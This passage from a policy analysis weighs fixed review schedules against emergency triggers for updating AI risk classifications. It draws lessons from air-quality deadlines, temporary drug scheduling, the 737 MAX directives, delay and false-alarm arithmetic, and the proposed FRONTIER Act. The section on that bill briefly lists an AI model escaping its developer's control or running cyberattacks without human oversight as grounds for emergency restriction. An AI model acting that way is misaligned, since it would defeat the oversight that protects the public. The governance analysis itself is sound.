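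The main advantage of setting a trigger in advance is that people can measure how often it is wrong. Ho and colleagues tested one that fires when the rate of AI progress doubles. In simulated data with a real doubling, it usually fired within two to three months. In simulations with no acceleration, it fired 38% of the time on average. In real data, they found that progress sped up 1.95 times in April 2024, just below the trigger's threshold. A slightly lower threshold would have caught that change but caused more false alarms.

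Nobody can check a judgement this way before somebody makes it. But judgement can be faster. In August 2026 OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical almost four months before the AI Security Institute published its results, so a rule that waited for proof would have been late.

Officials can abuse the same freedom to single out one company, as some suspected after the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, and companies can abuse it by deciding that a change is too small to count. Both would find this harder if they had to publish the evidence for their decisions soon afterwards, though METR's redacted report shows that secrecy can limit this check.

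Using several signals reduces the chance of missing a danger. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* places a system in the highest tier that any one measure indicates. This rule increases false alarms. If three independent signals each gave a false alarm in 10% of cases, at least one would do so in 27% of cases (1 − 0.9³). Requiring two of the three to agree would reduce that to about 3%, but would miss any danger that only one of them detected. Acting on any one signal is sensible for starting a review, because a false alarm then wastes only staff time. Before officials cut off a product that people rely on, it is worth waiting for a second signal unless the danger is immediate.

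## Review deadlines and emergency powers in drug control, air quality and aviation

Most AI risk classifications are a few years old, so it is not yet possible to tell from them how well a review deadline or an emergency power works over time. American officials have used both for decades in other fields. Air quality standards have a fixed review deadline, drug control law allows temporary emergency orders, and aviation regulators can order an urgent fix to an aircraft type and later turn that order into an ordinary rule.

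### The five-year deadline for air quality standards

The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review each of its limits on six common outdoor air pollutants at least every five years. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS) Review* (2025), a review has several stages, in which a committee of scientists helps the agency examine the latest research. EPA may consider only public health and welfare, not the cost of a stricter limit.

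| Pollutant | Previous review finished | Latest review finished | Years between | Next review due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particulate matter | 2020 | 2024 | 3 | 2029 |
| Ozone | 2015 | 2020 | 5 | 2025 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2010 | 2019 | 9 | 2024 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 2010 | 2018 | 8 | 2023 |
| Lead | 2008 | 2016 | 8 | 2021 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1994 | 2011 | 17 | 2016 |

EPA met the deadline in one of these six cases and missed it by about two months in the ozone review. The other four reviews took eight years or more. According to *NAAQS* (2026), an overview by the law firm Jenner & Block, every review except the one for particulate matter was overdue in April 2026.

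EPA has also missed many other Clean Air Act deadlines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty* examined more than 1,000 deadlines across the Act's main programmes for industrial sources and found that EPA had missed 84% of them, by an average of 4.3 years. The institute is a free-market advocacy group that criticises the agency, but government auditors have found long delays too. GAO's *Clean Air Act* (2005) found that 19 safety checks on toxic emission standards had passed their eight-year deadline, and that EPA had finished its first such check only in March 2005.

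When EPA misses a review deadline, the old limit stays in force. The Act lets citizens sue to make EPA carry out a required review, and court action contributed to many of the reviews it has finished. EPA set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not complete a review of it until 2008, three years after a federal court in Missouri ordered one. It then made the limit ten times stricter. Esworthy (2015), in *Air Quality*, notes that EPA's 2013 revision of the particulate standard was also partly a response to a court order and a consent agreement.

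Lawsuits enforce the deadline only when someone wants the review. Jenner & Block found no pending case over any of the five overdue reviews, and explained that environmental groups now expect a review to produce a result they would dislike. Such groups still sue when they expect a result they would like. In April 2026 several organisations asked a court to make EPA decide which areas of the country meet the stricter particulate limit it had adopted in 2024, a decision that was already overdue.

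Meeting a deadline does not guarantee a good review either. In 2018 EPA announced ways to speed up its reviews while disbanding a panel of specialists that had advised its staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020). In December 2020 it finished its reviews of ozone and particulate matter and kept both limits. A new administration reopened the particulate decision and in 2024 tightened the limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. That reconsideration was the only review in the table that met the deadline. EPA has since reversed its position again and asked a court to strike down the new limit, which would restore the old one without a new review.

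### Temporary drug scheduling

In American drug law, a "schedule" is a list of controlled drugs. The Controlled Substances Act has five, and Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. To add a drug permanently, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) must first ask health officials to assess it on eight factors. If they recommend against control, the DEA cannot schedule the drug. The DEA must also invite public comments, and a court can review its decision. The process can take years.

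Since 1984 the DEA has been able to control a drug temporarily, before completing the usual review, when it finds an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* (2025) describes the procedure. The agency gives 30 days' notice and considers only three of the eight factors required for permanent scheduling: the history and current pattern of abuse, its scale, and the risk to public health. The order lasts up to two years, and the DEA can extend it by a year if it has begun permanent scheduling. Courts cannot review a temporary order. The original limits were one year for the order and six months for the extension, and Congress doubled both in 2012.

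The Drug Enforcement Administration's *Scheduling Actions* (2025) lists 46 temporary orders from 1985 to mid-November 2025. The agency issued 14 of them before 2011 and 32 since, as chemists began producing new synthetic drugs faster than officials could assess them. The orders name 131 substances and one class of fentanyl relatives. Of the 109 substances named by the end of 2022, DEA rules later moved 96 to permanent control, and Congress added another seven in 2012. Three more, from 2013, have no later entry on the list, but this does not prove that control lapsed.

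The remaining three look like false alarms. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) reports that the DEA temporarily controlled two fentanyl relatives in 1985 because their structure resembled that of dangerous drugs, then released them in 1986 after finding no evidence of abuse potential. The DEA also released a stimulant, TFMPP, in 2004. Three out of 109 is a very low rate, and it is some evidence that false alarms are rare, because health officials can veto permanent control. But Schedule I status discourages the research that might clear a drug. Officials and researchers told GAO that getting all the approvals needed to study a Schedule I drug can take more than a year.

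The expiry date puts pressure on the DEA, because a drug drops off the list if the permanent rule is late. The agency finished its rule on three synthetic cannabinoids in May 2016 and its rule on ten stimulants in March 2017, both less than a week before the temporary control ran out. It has occasionally missed the deadline, and one fentanyl relative was off the list from May 1987 until January 1988.

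The 30 days' notice can also stop a mistake before it takes effect. In 2016 the DEA announced plans to control two compounds found in kratom, a plant that many Americans take as a stimulant or painkiller, but withdrew them after numerous objections. Its next attempt, in July 2026, was much narrower. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026), it covered one of the two compounds, above a set concentration, and three potent related compounds. The DEA had found no consumer sales of one of those three, but included it because a vendor was advertising it for future sale.

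### The 2018 order on fentanyl-related substances

Traffickers can change a fentanyl molecule slightly and sell a new drug that isn't on any list of controlled substances. In February 2018 the DEA responded with an order covering the whole class of substances that differ from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of chemical change. The class includes thousands of chemicals, many of which nobody has tested or even made.

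The order was useful because it was broad, but its breadth also made it impossible to make permanent in the ordinary way. Permanent control required an eight-factor assessment, and the health department doubted that it could assess thousands of substances at once. The DEA did not ask for the assessment until February 2020, the month the order was due to expire. Congress extended the order on 6 February, its last day, and extended it ten times in all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025). In December 2024 the DEA separately extended its control of seven named members of the class (Drug Enforcement Administration, 2024), presumably in case Congress let the rest lapse. When Congress made control of the class permanent in July 2025 with the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), the order had lasted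 almost seven and a half years, compared with a normal limit of three.

The order's effect is unclear. GAO found that in 2016 and 2017, police and customs laboratories reported 7,058 encounters with chemical relatives of fentanyl that were not individually listed, and 787 in the following two years. GAO did not determine the cause of the drop. The DEA had listed 11 of the most common ones by name shortly before the order, and China imposed its own class-wide controls in May 2019. Prosecutors rarely used the order at first, and three people were sentenced under it in fiscal years 2019 and 2020. This limited use could mean that the order deterred traffickers or that it was not needed.

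The class of fentanyl-related substances was too broad, and it also missed other strong opioids. By March 2021 health officials had assessed 15 of its members and found all of them dangerous, but these had already turned up on the illegal market, so they are weak evidence about the thousands that had not. Of 31 fentanyl relatives that the DEA had listed by name and that would otherwise fit the definition, five have medical uses. The 2025 law has no quick way to release a member of the class that proves harmless or useful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). Between August 2020 and October 2025 the DEA issued five temporary orders covering 19 nitazenes, a family of strong opioids whose different structure puts them outside the definition.

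Chemical structure is a proxy for a drug's danger, much as training compute is a proxy for an AI model's ability. A class-wide rule stops people from escaping it through small changes like those Nvidia made to its chips, but they can still switch to something the proxy does not measure.

### Emergency airworthiness directives and the Boeing 737 MAX

An airworthiness directive is a binding order from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, engine or part. Normally the FAA proposes the directive, takes comments and then issues a final rule. If the danger is too urgent for this process, the FAA sends an emergency directive straight to the aircraft's owners and operators, who must comply as soon as they receive it. It then publishes the directive in the Federal Register, which makes it binding on everyone else, and takes comments while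 the rule is in force.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused the flight software to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that gave operators three days to add instructions to the flight manual telling pilots how to recognise the problem and switch off the system that was moving the tail. The FAA published the directive as a final rule on 6 December and described it as an interim measure.

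The emergency directive did not change the software. In December 2018, the FAA's analysts estimated that, without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. A congressional committee revealed this estimate a year later. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, four months after the directive, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same software had activated, killing 157 people.

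China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU the day after that. The FAA followed on 13 March with an emergency order prohibiting flights, citing new evidence that linked the two crashes. The ordinary process took much longer. In August 2020 the FAA proposed a new directive that would require software that compares two sensors, changes to the wiring and a test flight for every aircraft. After public comments, it issued the final version that November and lifted the grounding, which had lasted 20 months.

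The first trigger worked quickly, and the FAA had a good estimate of the danger within weeks. But it mistakenly chose a weak interim measure and kept it when its analysts' figures supported a stronger one. A formal duty to reconsider the measure once the estimate was ready might have prevented the second crash, but only if officials had been willing to ground a new and commercially important aircraft.

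### What AI regulators can and cannot borrow

The most useful feature of the drug and aviation systems is that a temporary order or emergency directive leads to a slower process in which outsiders can comment and officials must justify the measure properly. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letters to Anthropic provided for neither this process nor the 30 days' notice that the DEA must give. Notice would be a problem for a model that is already public, since users could rush to exploit it, but it would work for an unreleased one.

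The European Commission's yearly review of the high-risk list could run late, as the air quality reviews did, because it also has no automatic consequence for lateness. EU governments and institutions can sue the Commission for failing to act, and Sweden won such a case in 2015, two years after the Commission missed a deadline on hormone-disrupting chemicals. Citizens and campaign groups mostly cannot sue, so the Commission faces less pressure than EPA did.

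Drug and aviation regulators also know exactly what they are regulating, because a drug has a fixed formula and an aircraft has an approved design and a registered owner. The FAA, for example, could count 45 American aircraft covered by its 2018 directive. An AI model, by contrast, may gain abilities when somebody gives it better tools, and nobody keeps a register of downloaded copies.

Regulators in these fields also have better evidence of harm than AI regulators do. The EPA has air monitors and decades of health studies. The DEA's database collects results from federal laboratories, 50 state laboratory systems and more than 100 local ones. Crash investigators have flight recorders, and they published a preliminary report on the Lion Air crash within a month. The closest equivalent in AI is a developer's own usage logs, which outsiders rarely see. AI regulators who wait for the kind of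 proof the FAA had in March 2019 will usually wait longer, and for some harms that proof may never exist.

The greatest difference is speed. Scientists' knowledge of lead changed between 1978 and 2008, but its toxicity did not. With AI, the technology changes as well. If models' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the pace METR estimated, they would grow almost fiftyfold during a process as long as the 737 MAX grounding. A follow-up rule that named one model would probably be obsolete before officials finished it, while one that described a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a defended network without help, would still apply to later models.

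## Calculating when a trigger beats a schedule

The air quality, drug and aviation regulators differed in how often they reviewed their rules, how long they took to act and how many false alarms they raised. Simple arithmetic shows how much each factor matters and when an emergency trigger is worth having.

### The average delay after a sudden change

Suppose an AI system suddenly becomes more dangerous, for instance because somebody builds better tools for it, and officials review its classification every T months. If the change is equally likely to come at any point between two reviews, the next review comes T/2 months later on average. Officials and firms then need some further time, Ls, to decide, adopt the new rule and comply with it.

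average delay with a schedule alone = T/2 + Ls

An emergency trigger added to the schedule catches a share p of sudden changes and leads to a new classification after a lag of Le. The scheduled review still catches the rest.

average delay with a trigger and a backstop = p × Le + (1 − p) × (T/2 + Ls)

Suppose reviews are yearly (T = 12), the lag is nine months after a review and one month after a trigger, and the trigger catches 60% of changes. With the schedule alone, the average delay is 6 + 9 = 15 months. Adding the trigger reduces it to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 15 = 6.6 months.

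Six of those 6.6 months come from the changes that the trigger misses. Making a fast trigger even faster therefore gains very little, while raising p from 60% to 70% cuts the average by another 1.4 months. More frequent reviews would not match the trigger, because the nine-month lag would remain even if officials reviewed the classification continuously.

The lags in the EU and US cases are more realistic inputs. The European Commission published its first yearly review almost 12 months after its evidence cutoff. If it had adopted a new high-risk entry that day, Parliament and the Council would have had three months to object, and firms might have had four months to comply, as they did with the ban on nudification apps. Ls would then be about 19 months. Le would be about 11 months, the time the ban took from the start of the Grok scandal.

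The United States had no scheduled review of AI models in June 2026. The nearest comparison is the yearly Wassenaar list, which BIS took an average of 10.4 months to adopt in the four rounds from 2014 to 2019. The letter to Anthropic, by contrast, came three days after the release of its models. Anthropic reports on risk at least every six months and published its August report 30 days after the cutoff. It also allows 30 days for an analysis between reports.

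| Case | T | Ls | Le | Schedule alone | With trigger and backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 12 | 9 | 1 | 15 | 6.6 |
| EU high-risk list | 12 | 19 | 11 | 25 | 16.6 |
| US export controls | 12 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 16.4 | 6.6 |
| Anthropic's risk reports | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.2 |

All figures are in months, and every row assumes that the trigger catches 60% of changes, because nobody has measured the real share. In the EU case, a trigger saves 8.4 months, as in the illustration, but the average delay is still well over a year. Even that result depended on a suitable bill already being under negotiation. Anthropic's trigger saves less than two months because its scheduled reports are already frequent and quick.

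The formula also assumes that reviews happen on time and catch every change they should. If each yearly review had only a 50% chance of catching a change, the average delay in the illustration would rise by 12 months to 27 months under the schedule, and would be 11.4 months with the trigger. Lateness matters just as much. Under the five-year deadline for air quality standards, a new finding should wait two and a half years on average. A finding that arrived at a random moment in EPA's latest completed reviews would have waited 5.3 years on average, because more findings arrive during a long gap between reviews than during a short one.

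Because p matters so much, officials have good reason to work on it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, suggests that people who estimate AI risks should record every assumption behind an estimate and the evidence for it. One such assumption is how much expertise each step of an attack requires. When a new model or a new kind of attack appears, they can then see which assumptions to recheck. Participants generally agreed that updates should follow substantive changes in the evidence, not just the calendar, but they did not agree on how often to update.

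*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) offers a formula for scheduling reviews, meant for companies that track regulations. A company rates each rule from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to change, how important a change would be, how much depends on it and how unsettled the law is. It multiplies the four ratings to get V, then reviews the rule every 30 ÷ (V + 0.05) days. In the paper's hypothetical examples, the company reviews stable guidance every 573 days and urgent, unsettled rules every 38. The formula suits dangerous AI poorly because multiplying the ratings would give a long interval to a rule that rarely needs changing but matters enormously.

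### When false alarms cancel the benefit

A trigger also has costs, because it sometimes gives a false alarm. Let λ be the number of sudden changes a year, d the harm done by each month of wrong classification, f the number of false alarms a year and c the cost of each one. The trigger pays when

λ × d × p × (T/2 + Ls − Le) > f × c

The left side is the harm the trigger prevents each year by shortening the delay, and the right side is the yearly cost of its false alarms.

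Suppose a sudden change comes every two years (λ = 0.5) and each month of wrong classification does $10 million of harm. With the illustrative lags, the trigger prevents 0.5 × 10 × 8.4 = $42 million of harm a year. Two false alarms a year at $5 million each would cost $10 million, so the trigger is worth having. It would stop being worth having if each false alarm cost more than $21 million.

With Anthropic's lags, the same trigger costs more than it saves. It speeds up each change by only 1.8 months, so it prevents $9 million of harm a year, while the false alarms still cost $10 million. A regulator that reviews often and acts quickly needs an emergency power less than a slow one does, although a slow regulator will probably find it harder to build a fast trigger.

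Officials can usually make a trigger more sensitive, which raises both p and f. Suppose a lower threshold in the illustration raised p from 60% to 80% and f from two false alarms a year to six. It would prevent another $14 million of harm but add $20 million in costs, so the original threshold would be better. If a false alarm led only to a review that cost $200,000 in staff time, however, the four extra alarms would cost $0.8 million, and the more sensitive trigger would clearly be better.

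### What a false alarm can cost

The best-documented cost of a sudden reclassification is Nvidia's. For the quarter in which the US government began to require a licence for the H20 chip, Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments, and $2.5 billion of sales that it could not ship. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. Adding these figures up would exaggerate the damage, because they probably overlap, lost sales are not lost profit, and some of the money went to other companies.

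If the trigger gives one false alarm for each real change, λ and f cancel out. With the $4.5 billion charge as c and the illustrative lags, the trigger then pays only if wrong classification does more than $536 million of harm a month ($4,500 million ÷ 8.4 months). The later promise to grant the licences does not prove that the alarm was false, since the government may have reconsidered the trade and not the risk.

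The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models seem to have cost the company much less. *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, compared forecasts made before and during the shutdown. The chance that Anthropic would go public before late May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%, and the low end of the forecast range for its value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. The central estimates hardly changed, except for a rise in value that the analyst attributed to SpaceX's strong stock market debut. After the controls ended, the low end recovered to about $720 billion. Anthropic priced its share sale on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than the central forecast made during the shutdown. These figures exclude losses to customers who went without the models.

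Some of the harm may outlast the controls, because customers who lose a tool overnight have reason to plan for losing it again. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar restrictions could return and damage its reputation whatever the final outcome, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Reuters, via Business Standard, 2026). Companies routinely list risks in a prospectus that may never occur, so the warning is weak evidence of actual harm.

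An emergency power can also be costly in years when nobody uses it, because firms may delay investing when they don't know which rules will apply. In *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, Gulen and Ion (2016) compared American companies' investment with an index of policy uncertainty drawn from news reports. According to Purdue University (2017), they estimated that a doubling of the index is associated with an average fall of about 8.7% in quarterly investment rates. The link was stronger for companies whose investments are hard to reverse and for those that depend on government spending. Investment in a data centre is hard to reverse, so AI companies might be among the more sensitive.

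Lee and Jeon (2025) later reassessed the evidence with a larger sample and found no robust relationship between the policy uncertainty index and corporate investment. Uncertainty about monetary policy had a more reliable effect, which lasted up to eight quarters. The Purdue figure is therefore best treated as a possible size of the effect rather than an established one.

Studies of particular policies are more relevant to classification. Basaglia, Berestycki and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Policy Uncertainty and Firms' and Investors' Behavior*, found that uncertainty about US climate policy reduced capital spending, jobs and research in carbon-intensive firms, and that patents fell too. They separated this from the effect of the policy changes themselves. Investors had two years' notice before the EU began enforcing its data protection law, the GDPR, in May 2018. After enforcement began,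 American investors led 21% fewer European venture deals per month, relative to American deals, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025). The total value of these deals fell by about $1.6 billion a year, though the effect eased with time. Some of the decline may have come from uncertainty about how officials would apply the law, but much of it probably came from the cost of the rules themselves, which firms would bear under any method of updating.

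Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026) reviewed this kind of research in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*. They concluded that the evidence that uncertainty hinders innovation is stronger and more consistent than the evidence that regulation itself does. They cite a study of American medical devices in which the first device in a new category took about a third longer to approve than later ones. The delays shrank when regulators published objective guidance. Publishing the criteria for a trigger might similarly reduce its cost.

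Fixed dates do not remove uncertainty, however. Chen (2024), in *The Dynamic Efficiency of Policy Uncertainty*, studied American wind farm developers, who knew when government support would expire but not whether Congress would renew it. The uncertainty made them build sooner, before better turbines were available. A lapse in the policy cut their perceived chance of renewal to 30%, and Chen estimated that removing the uncertainty would have been worth $5.9 billion to society. A firm that knows the date of a review but cannot predict the result is in a similar position.

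The evidence suggests adding a yearly cost, u, to the right side of the formula, so that the trigger is worthwhile when the harm it prevents exceeds f × c + u. This cost is the investment that firms give up because of the trigger, beyond what they would give up under a schedule alone. None of these studies measured u for AI risk classifications. It is probably small for a trigger that only opens a review under published criteria and much larger for one that can switch off a product without warning.

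### Random drift and steady growth

The formulas so far cover sudden changes. For gradual change, the strongest argument for triggers comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to keep a system near its target. In *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, Åström and Bernhardsson (1999) compared pushing a randomly drifting quantity back to zero at fixed times with doing so only when it has strayed too far.

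This calculation uses units in which the expected squared error grows by 1 per unit of time. If the controller resets the quantity every h units, the expected squared error climbs from 0 to h between resets, so its average is h/2. If the controller instead waits until the error reaches a limit D in either direction, the average time between resets is D², and the average squared error is D²/6. When D² equals h, both methods make the same average number of resets, and the event-based method has an average squared error of h/6, a third of the scheduled method's.

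The event-based method works better because random drift is uneven. A scheduled correction is wasted when the quantity has hardly moved, and comes too late when it has moved a long way. The event-based method outperformed conventional digital control, which spreads each correction over the whole interval, by 4.7 to 1. Åström and Bernhardsson concluded that most of this advantage came from the timing of the corrections. They also found that the advantage grows when errors compound and corrections are far apart, which may matter for AI if it increasingly speeds up its own development.

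*Innovation-Based Sampling for New Information* (2026) cites later proofs that support this result. For this kind of drift and a fixed average number of samples, they show that sampling when the quantity has moved a set distance is the best possible rule for an observer who assumes that nothing changes between samples. *Sporadic control of first order linear stochastic systems* found that triggers can still beat fixed times when the controller must wait a minimum time between corrections.

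But a trigger works only if someone keeps monitoring. By Åström and Bernhardsson's formula for a controller that checks at intervals, checking ten times for every correction, on average, raises the average squared error about 45% above that of continuous monitoring, which is still less than half the error of the scheduled method. For AI, this would mean running inexpensive tests many times for each reclassification. A regulator that tests a model only once a year has no trigger in this sense.

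Triggers can also lose their advantage when corrections are rare or capacity is short. In simulations, *Distributed Event-based State Estimation* (2015) found that event-based updating cut messages between devices by roughly 80% before errors rose noticeably, but slow, regular updates did better when the devices could send very few messages. *On the trade-off between event-based and periodic state estimation under bandwidth constraints* (2023) compares the two methods when many systems share a limited channel. A rota guarantees each system a turn. An office that could assess two models a month would take 17 months to review the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, but no model would wait longer than that. With triggers, several alarms could arrive in one month and compete for the same staff.

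A trigger's advantage over a schedule comes entirely from randomness. *Adaptive sampling for linear state estimation* (2009) shows that adding a known trend to random drift leaves the problem unchanged, because the observer can subtract the trend. Officials who knew exactly how fast AI would improve could write every future threshold into the rule today and would need neither triggers nor reviews.

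If they preferred to update the rule in steps, a trigger would behave exactly like a schedule. The same happens with prices in one of the standard cases in *Inflation and the Distortion of Relative Prices* (2026), where firms change a price once it has moved a set distance from its target. With constant inflation and no other shocks, every price lasts for the same length of time.

METR estimates that AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year (2^3.3). If that growth were perfectly steady, a trigger set at each doubling would fire every 3.6 months, and one set at each tenfold increase would fire about once a year. A fixed schedule could use the same dates without any testing, and firms would know them in advance.

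Real growth is less predictable. The UK's AI Security Institute first estimated that AI hacking ability doubled every eight months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months. Reviews scheduled every eight months to match the doublings would each have come more than three months late by the revised figure. A trigger tied to measured ability would have adjusted automatically. This argument for triggers weakens as forecasts become more reliable, but it will not disappear, because no trend line can predict the day somebody finds a way around a model's safeguards.

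### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formulas treat p and f as fixed properties of a trigger, but the people who decide when to use emergency powers act under political pressure. In February 2026, four months before the export controls, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, according to the company's prospectus. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The false alarm rate for a company in dispute with the government may therefore differ from the rate for its competitors, and a single value of f would hide the difference, though these events don't prove that the controls were a punishment. Pressure can also lengthen the delay, as it may have done when the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the agency's analysts estimated the danger.

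Companies also respond to the rules, as Nvidia did with its chips. Once developers learn what sets off a trigger, p is likely to fall. If it fell from 60% to 30% in the illustration, the average delay would rise from 6.6 months to 10.8. Fabrizio (2013) points out in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* that firms that expect new rules may respond differently to the current ones, which can make the current ones less effective. Trigger criteria that developers cannot easily satisfy on paper, such as success in breaking into a network the developer has never seen, would slow the decline in p.

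The formulas also assume that harm builds up evenly and stops when the classification changes. That is reasonable for a biased recruitment tool, but not for a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers, or one that helps somebody start an epidemic. Suppose that each month of wrong classification carried a 2% chance of an irreversible disaster. With the illustrative lags, the chance of disaster before the classification changed would be about 26% under the schedule alone and about 12% with the trigger, which would still be intolerable for every sudden change.

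Irreversible harm is a strong reason to accept more false alarms, since officials can undo a false alarm. It also calls for faster triggers, because a lag of one month, or even three days, may be too long once a dangerous model is public. A warning before release, like OpenAI's about Astra, lets a company strengthen its safeguards without taking anything away from users.

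## Rules that combine a schedule with a trigger

A single rule can contain both a scheduled review and an emergency trigger. The idea goes back to planned adaptation, which McCray, Oye and Petersen described in 2010 and later researchers call planned adaptive regulation. Under this approach, officials can commit to re-examining a rule on a set date, after a defined event, or both.

The most detailed attempt to combine a schedule with a trigger for AI is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July. It had five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and places the heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $5 billion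 and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. Congress did not appear to have passed it by early December. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Regular reviews behind the triggers

Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers must hire an independent evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator reports on the developer's safeguards at least every six months. It must also report within seven days of concluding that new information or a new ability invalidates an earlier finding. The department can order another assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident.

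Under this design, the evaluator judges whether circumstances have changed enough to matter, a decision that Kwon and Casper thought developers should not make alone. But the seven-day period starts only when the evaluator reaches its conclusion, so an inattentive evaluator could miss a change altogether. The six-monthly report serves as the backstop review.

The bill also applies planned adaptation to the tests. Evaluators must explain in their licence applications how their methods will keep pace with technology, and they lose the licence if those methods become obsolete. But the developer chooses its evaluator, which gives evaluators a commercial reason to be lenient. The department can counter this by revoking the licence of an evaluator that misses serious weaknesses.

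### Short emergency measures on weaker evidence

Officials can reasonably act on incomplete evidence if the measure will soon end unless they prove their case. American drug law allows temporary orders of up to two years on this basis. The FRONTIER Act sets much shorter time limits. It lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Act defines this as a present or impending risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute to the incident in one of several ways, such as helping to build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

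The Secretary can issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The Secretary must first warn the developer and let it fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow this. The order lasts at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

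The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the department must show that adequate evidence supports the order and share the information it relied on. Courts can review a final order, but they can review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds.

Before making a formal finding, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods that the Secretary has published. This duty does not apply if the Secretary has published none, which could discourage a Secretary who wants more discretion from publishing any. Legislators could fix this by requiring the department to publish its methods first.

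If officials miss the deadline for a final order, the restriction expires even if they still think the model is dangerous. They cannot then issue another provisional order for the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed. Holding officials responsible for their own delay is fair to the developer, but it could be disastrous for the public if the danger is real. A single extension of a week or two, granted by a judge, would reduce that risk without letting the measure continue indefinitely.

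### Thresholds that adjust by formula

A formula allows a threshold to change without a new political decision. Under American merger law, Congress in 2000 set $50 million as the basic size above which companies must report a planned merger. Officials now adjust the figure every year in line with gross national product, and it had reached $126.4 million by 2025.

The 2025 and 2026 proposals for AI thresholds rely mostly on scheduled decisions. Erben and colleagues recommend a review twice a year. The FRONTIER Act requires one at least every two years, and officials must publish their decision and reasons. De Mooy proposes a public threshold, based on computation or ability, that changes over time, along with tests for dangerous capabilities and checks for important changes after training.

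A formula for compute is harder to write than one for money because legislators must first choose what the threshold should follow. Suppose it starts at 10^26 FLOP and t is the number of years since then. Using a growth rate of 4.5 times a year for the compute used in training, within the range that Erben and colleagues cite, and the sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability that Ho and colleagues estimated, the two main options are:

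threshold that follows the frontier = 10^26 × 4.5^t

threshold that follows a fixed level of ability = 10^26 ÷ 6^t

After two years, the threshold would be about 2 × 10^27 FLOP under the frontier formula and 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP under the fixed-ability formula, a difference of more than 700 times. Ho and colleagues' estimates vary so widely that the fixed-ability formula could give anything from 4 × 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

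The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Yet it directs them to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. If smaller models become dangerous, officials will be unable to lower the threshold to cover them. The European Commission can move its own threshold in either direction.

Another kind of formula sets the threshold by rank. Each January, officials could publish the training compute of the twentieth-largest model and use it as that year's threshold. Developers would know the threshold before they started training, and nobody would have to forecast progress. But a dangerous model would fall below the threshold once twenty larger ones existed, so this formula suits reporting duties better than duties to maintain safeguards.

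### Leaving a class as easily as entering it

Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order must state the criteria for lifting it. The Secretary must lift the order if the developer meets those criteria or the danger has passed. When a developer applies to have an order lifted, the Secretary must respond with written reasons within 14 days. De Mooy would go further and let developers appeal to a different government authority. She also proposes that if a pre-release review is not finished by its deadline, the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a defined legal power.

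The EU makes it hard to take a use off the high-risk list, because a removal must not lower overall protection. Its 2026 amending law adds a more modest option for AI in some regulated products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that limit some high-risk duties where product law already gives equal or better protection. These systems remain classified as high-risk but no longer have to meet the same requirement twice.

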